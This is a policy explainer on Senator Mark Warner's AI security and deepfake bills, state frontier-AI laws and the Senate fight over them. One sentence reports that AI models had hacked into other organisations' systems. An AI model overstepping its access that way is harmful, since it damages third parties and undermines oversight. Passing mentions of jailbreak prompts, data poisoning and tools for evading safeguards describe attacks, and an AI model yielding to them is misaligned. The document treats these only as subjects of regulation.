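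| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026, Warner alone | Companies give the NSA access to frontier models 21 days before release | Attorney General; at least $100,000 a day | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | 24 September 2026, with Brian Schatz (D) | Companies test frontier models and give the government access 45 days before release | New AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

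### Voluntary reporting

Warner first tried to address the reporting problem that vendors had described to him in private. The Senate's 2023 intelligence authorisation bill, which his committee wrote, called for a government strategy for engaging AI vendors but imposed no requirements on them.

The Federal AI Risk Management Act followed that November, with Moran, a Republican from Kansas, as lead sponsor and Warner as cosponsor. The bill would have required federal agencies to use the NIST framework that Warner had asked companies about in his April letters. It would have affected AI companies mainly as suppliers to the government.

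The 2024 bill, which Sen. Mark Warner's office described in *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), was more ambitious. It would have adapted for AI a system that already works for ordinary software. When someone finds a bug, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives it a number, and NIST adds it to the National Vulnerability Database, where anyone who runs the software can look it up. Weaknesses in AI often fit this system badly. A prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules doesn't exploit a faulty line of code, and a developer can't always fix poisoned training data with a patch. The bill would have required NIST to update its database for AI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to update the CVE programme or build a new process.

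The bill would also have set up a public database of AI incidents, including near misses. Warner kept this idea in his July 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which separates three things:

- A security vulnerability is a weakness that an outsider could exploit, for example by poisoning data, stealing the model or getting round its safeguards.
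- A security incident is an event that materially increases the risk of someone extracting information about a system without permission, or their ability to manipulate it.
- A safety incident is an event that materially increases the risk of a system endangering life, health, property or the environment.

Both kinds of incident are defined by an increase in risk, so an event can qualify even if nobody was hurt. For example, if a hospital's model began to recommend dangerous doses and a nurse caught the error, the hospital could report it. Warner's office says he modelled the scheme on safety reporting in aviation.

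But all of this reporting was voluntary. It would have helped companies that wanted to warn others, but a company could still have kept quiet, as OpenAI did after its 2023 break-in. The 2024 bill demanded little of IBM and the trade group ITI, so it is unsurprising that both endorsed it. IBM also urged Congress to fund the existing systems properly. This was a real concern because NIST had already warned of backlogs in processing ordinary bugs, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

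One part of the bill became law. Warner and Tillis had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency to study attacks on AI and give outside researchers a place to test systems. Congress established a centre of that name in the intelligence authorisation act for 2025, which it passed in December 2024 as part of the annual defence bill.

### Mandatory access to new models

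On 21 July 2026, three years after the White House announcement, Warner released a package of bills on data centres, competition, workers and national security. His office listed them in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). One, the AI AGENT Act, would let trusted AI agents act for consumers on large online platforms if the agents served their users' interests and met privacy and security standards.

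The Secure AI Development Act was the package's main security bill. In remarks prepared for the Senate floor and obtained by Axios (*Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026), Warner argued that the country tends to suffer its worst security lapses when officials see a danger coming but wait for a disaster before acting.

The bill would require a company to give the NSA's centre access to a frontier model, including its weights and any software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The company would also have to enter the model in a NIST registry. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) called the proposal the first federal mandate for access before release, but "without a formal licensing regime". The NSA could offer guidance on any dangers it found, but the company would not have to follow it and could release the model after the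 21 days. King & Spalding adds that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing by then.

Warner defined a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This improves on the scope clause of the July 2023 commitments, which could exclude a dangerous model if a stronger one already existed. The words "could be modified" also matter for open models, which people often retrain after release. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from government, industry and outside research, would develop the tests for deciding which models qualify. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, but the bill sets no deadline for the tests. Until the tests exist, a company would have to guess whether its model qualified.

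A company would face a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day it kept a model available without the NSA's guidance, or $36.5 million over a year. That would hurt a small developer but not a very large one. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company could therefore release a model early, wait for the notice and then comply without paying anything. If it had published the weights, withdrawing the model would achieve very little, because other people would already have copies.

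The bill also appears hastily drafted, since it would require the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order, which was no longer in force.

Warner introduced the bill without a co-sponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5061 (119th)*, still lists it there. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

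### The September bill and Cruz's objection

Two months later, on 24 September, Warner and Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced a stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. By then, AI companies had admitted that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Warner told Virginia reporters that day, "It feels like this issue has arrived" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

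The bill would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Under its main terms, as reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security.

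These terms fix two of the main weaknesses of the July bill, which left incident reporting voluntary and let a company disregard the NSA's advice. Warner's September proposal would make reporting compulsory and give the new board standards to enforce. It would also more than double the time the government has with a model, to 45 days, which is 50% longer than the maximum in Trump's voluntary framework.

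Warner planned to ask for unanimous consent on the day he introduced the bill, though he told reporters that it "probably won't happen". He made the request on 29 September. He told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. He warned that if Congress got safety wrong, it might also miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Schatz argued that companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would not put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also spoke for the bill.

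Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and that was enough to stop it. Roll Call reports four reasons:

- The bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. Cruz preferred a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
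- Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and both parties should be involved.

Cruz had good reason to complain about haste. The bill was five days old and would have created a new regulator for one of the country's largest industries. Passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped committee hearings and a recorded vote. Warner expected to lose, so he was probably trying to put the objection on record as much as to pass the bill.

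The China argument is weaker because Cruz says he wants a law too. He told the Senate that he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had relayed a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, which is more than Warner asked for in July. It would also have overridden state AI laws. If Cruz could accept anything like that draft, his main disagreement with Warner is over who runs the system and whether states may keep their own rules. Those questions are also hard to settle. On the morning of Warner's request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,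 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

Not all Republicans agreed with Cruz. Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote in the Washington Post that day that frontier models should have to be tested before release. Tillis, who had worked with Warner on the 2024 bill, was more cautious and talked about "self-imposed regs" and some form of certification. Trump was hosting AI executives at the White House that day, and when asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

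On 1 October Warner said that he would keep pushing the bill, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue after the elections, before the new Congress arrived. By early December the bill had not become law. Both it and the July bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce them.

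Warner's chances should improve once Democrats control the Senate. Cruz will lose the Commerce chairmanship, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 7 October that she had released her own principles for an AI law, including federal testing. A friendlier chair could give Warner's bill the hearings it didn't get before. But one senator can still block unanimous consent, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill if it passes.

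### Deepfakes

Warner was slower to write a law on deepfakes, although he had proposed one idea in 2018. That year he circulated a policy paper, *Potential Policy Proposals for Regulation of Social Media and Technology Firms*, which proposed limiting Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Someone who had proved in court that a faked video defamed them or invaded their privacy could notify the platform of the judgment. If the platform then let people upload the video again, the victim could sue the platform. This would have spared victims from hunting down each new copy, but only after they had won a lawsuit against whoever posted the first one.

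When Sen. Mark Warner asked companies for promises on intimate imagery in August 2023, his office listed three of his technology bills. None was written specifically for AI, and none has passed.

The RESTRICT Act, which Warner introduced with Thune, dealt with technology from foreign adversaries, so it might have covered a deepfake app made in China but not one made in California.

The SAFE TECH Act came closer to the 2018 idea. It would have removed Section 230's protection for paid content and for claims such as cyber-stalking, harassment and discrimination. Someone harassed with sexual deepfakes, or deceived by a scam advertisement with a cloned celebrity voice, could then have sued the platform that carried the material. But removing the protection would not have created a new right to sue, so the victim would still have had to show that the platform itself had broken some other law.

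The Honest Ads Act, which Klobuchar led and Warner helped write, would have required online political advertisements to carry the same disclaimers as those on television and radio. The disclaimers would have shown voters who paid for an advertisement, but not whether it contained a deepfake of a candidate. The bill also did not cover deepfakes that people posted for free.

Other senators wrote the main deepfake bills that followed. Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio and video of federal candidates when the aim is to influence an election or raise money. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill in August 2026 as introduced but not advanced. Dick Durbin's DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, passed the Senate in January 2026.

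The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by Cruz and Klobuchar, was the one that became law. Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz later stopped Warner's bill by objecting to a request for unanimous consent.

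This law would help the colleague in the earlier deepfake example more than any of the voluntary commitments would. The man who posted the pictures would be committing a crime, and she could have them taken down within two days. But the law places no requirements on the company that developed the model.

In June 2026, Warner joined Schatz and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, in introducing the AI Labeling Act, which his office announced in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026). The bill would require visible and machine-readable labels on AI-made images, video and audio, and would have developers and major social media platforms work together so that users could check what they saw. It would make the 2023 watermarking promise a legal duty. Warner seems to have been a partner rather than the main author, since the Authors Guild thanked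 Schatz and Curtis for "reintroducing" the bill.

His own deepfake bill arrived with the July package. The SAFE AI Act deals with AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. According to the announcement from his office, it would:

- set up a process, led by NIST, to test and verify AI models;
- stop federal agencies from buying AI systems capable of generating such images;
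- ban software designed to get round AI safety controls;
- let survivors sue when someone uses their likeness to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The ban on federal purchases could give developers a strong commercial reason to build better safeguards. But "capable of generating" is a very broad test. People can easily retrain open image models to make sexual deepfakes, so a strict reading might stop the government from buying almost any of them. The ban on tools for evading safeguards is better targeted, because it would reach the people who remove the filters. The right to sue, as his office describes it, covers only material depicting children, so an adult victim would have to rely on Durbin's bill, if the House passes it.

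Warner's office also said in July that he would soon reintroduce a bipartisan bill to make financial regulators address AI-generated content, including deepfakes, that could disrupt markets. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists a Warner bill on AI in finance with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as co-sponsor from 6 August.

### What state law now requires

While Warner's bills waited in Congress, three states made some of the 2023 promises compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The laws most fully cover the promise to report publicly on new models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with the state laws and finds them closely matched on published safety frameworks, which cover the security of model weights, and largely matched on reports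 about each new model. The promise to share information with governments has become a duty to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that large frontier developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year from 2028, which goes beyond anything the companies promised in 2023. The three laws do much less about watermarking, bug bounties and research on bias. New York's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out many of the smaller companies whose cheap, popular models worried Warner in 2023.
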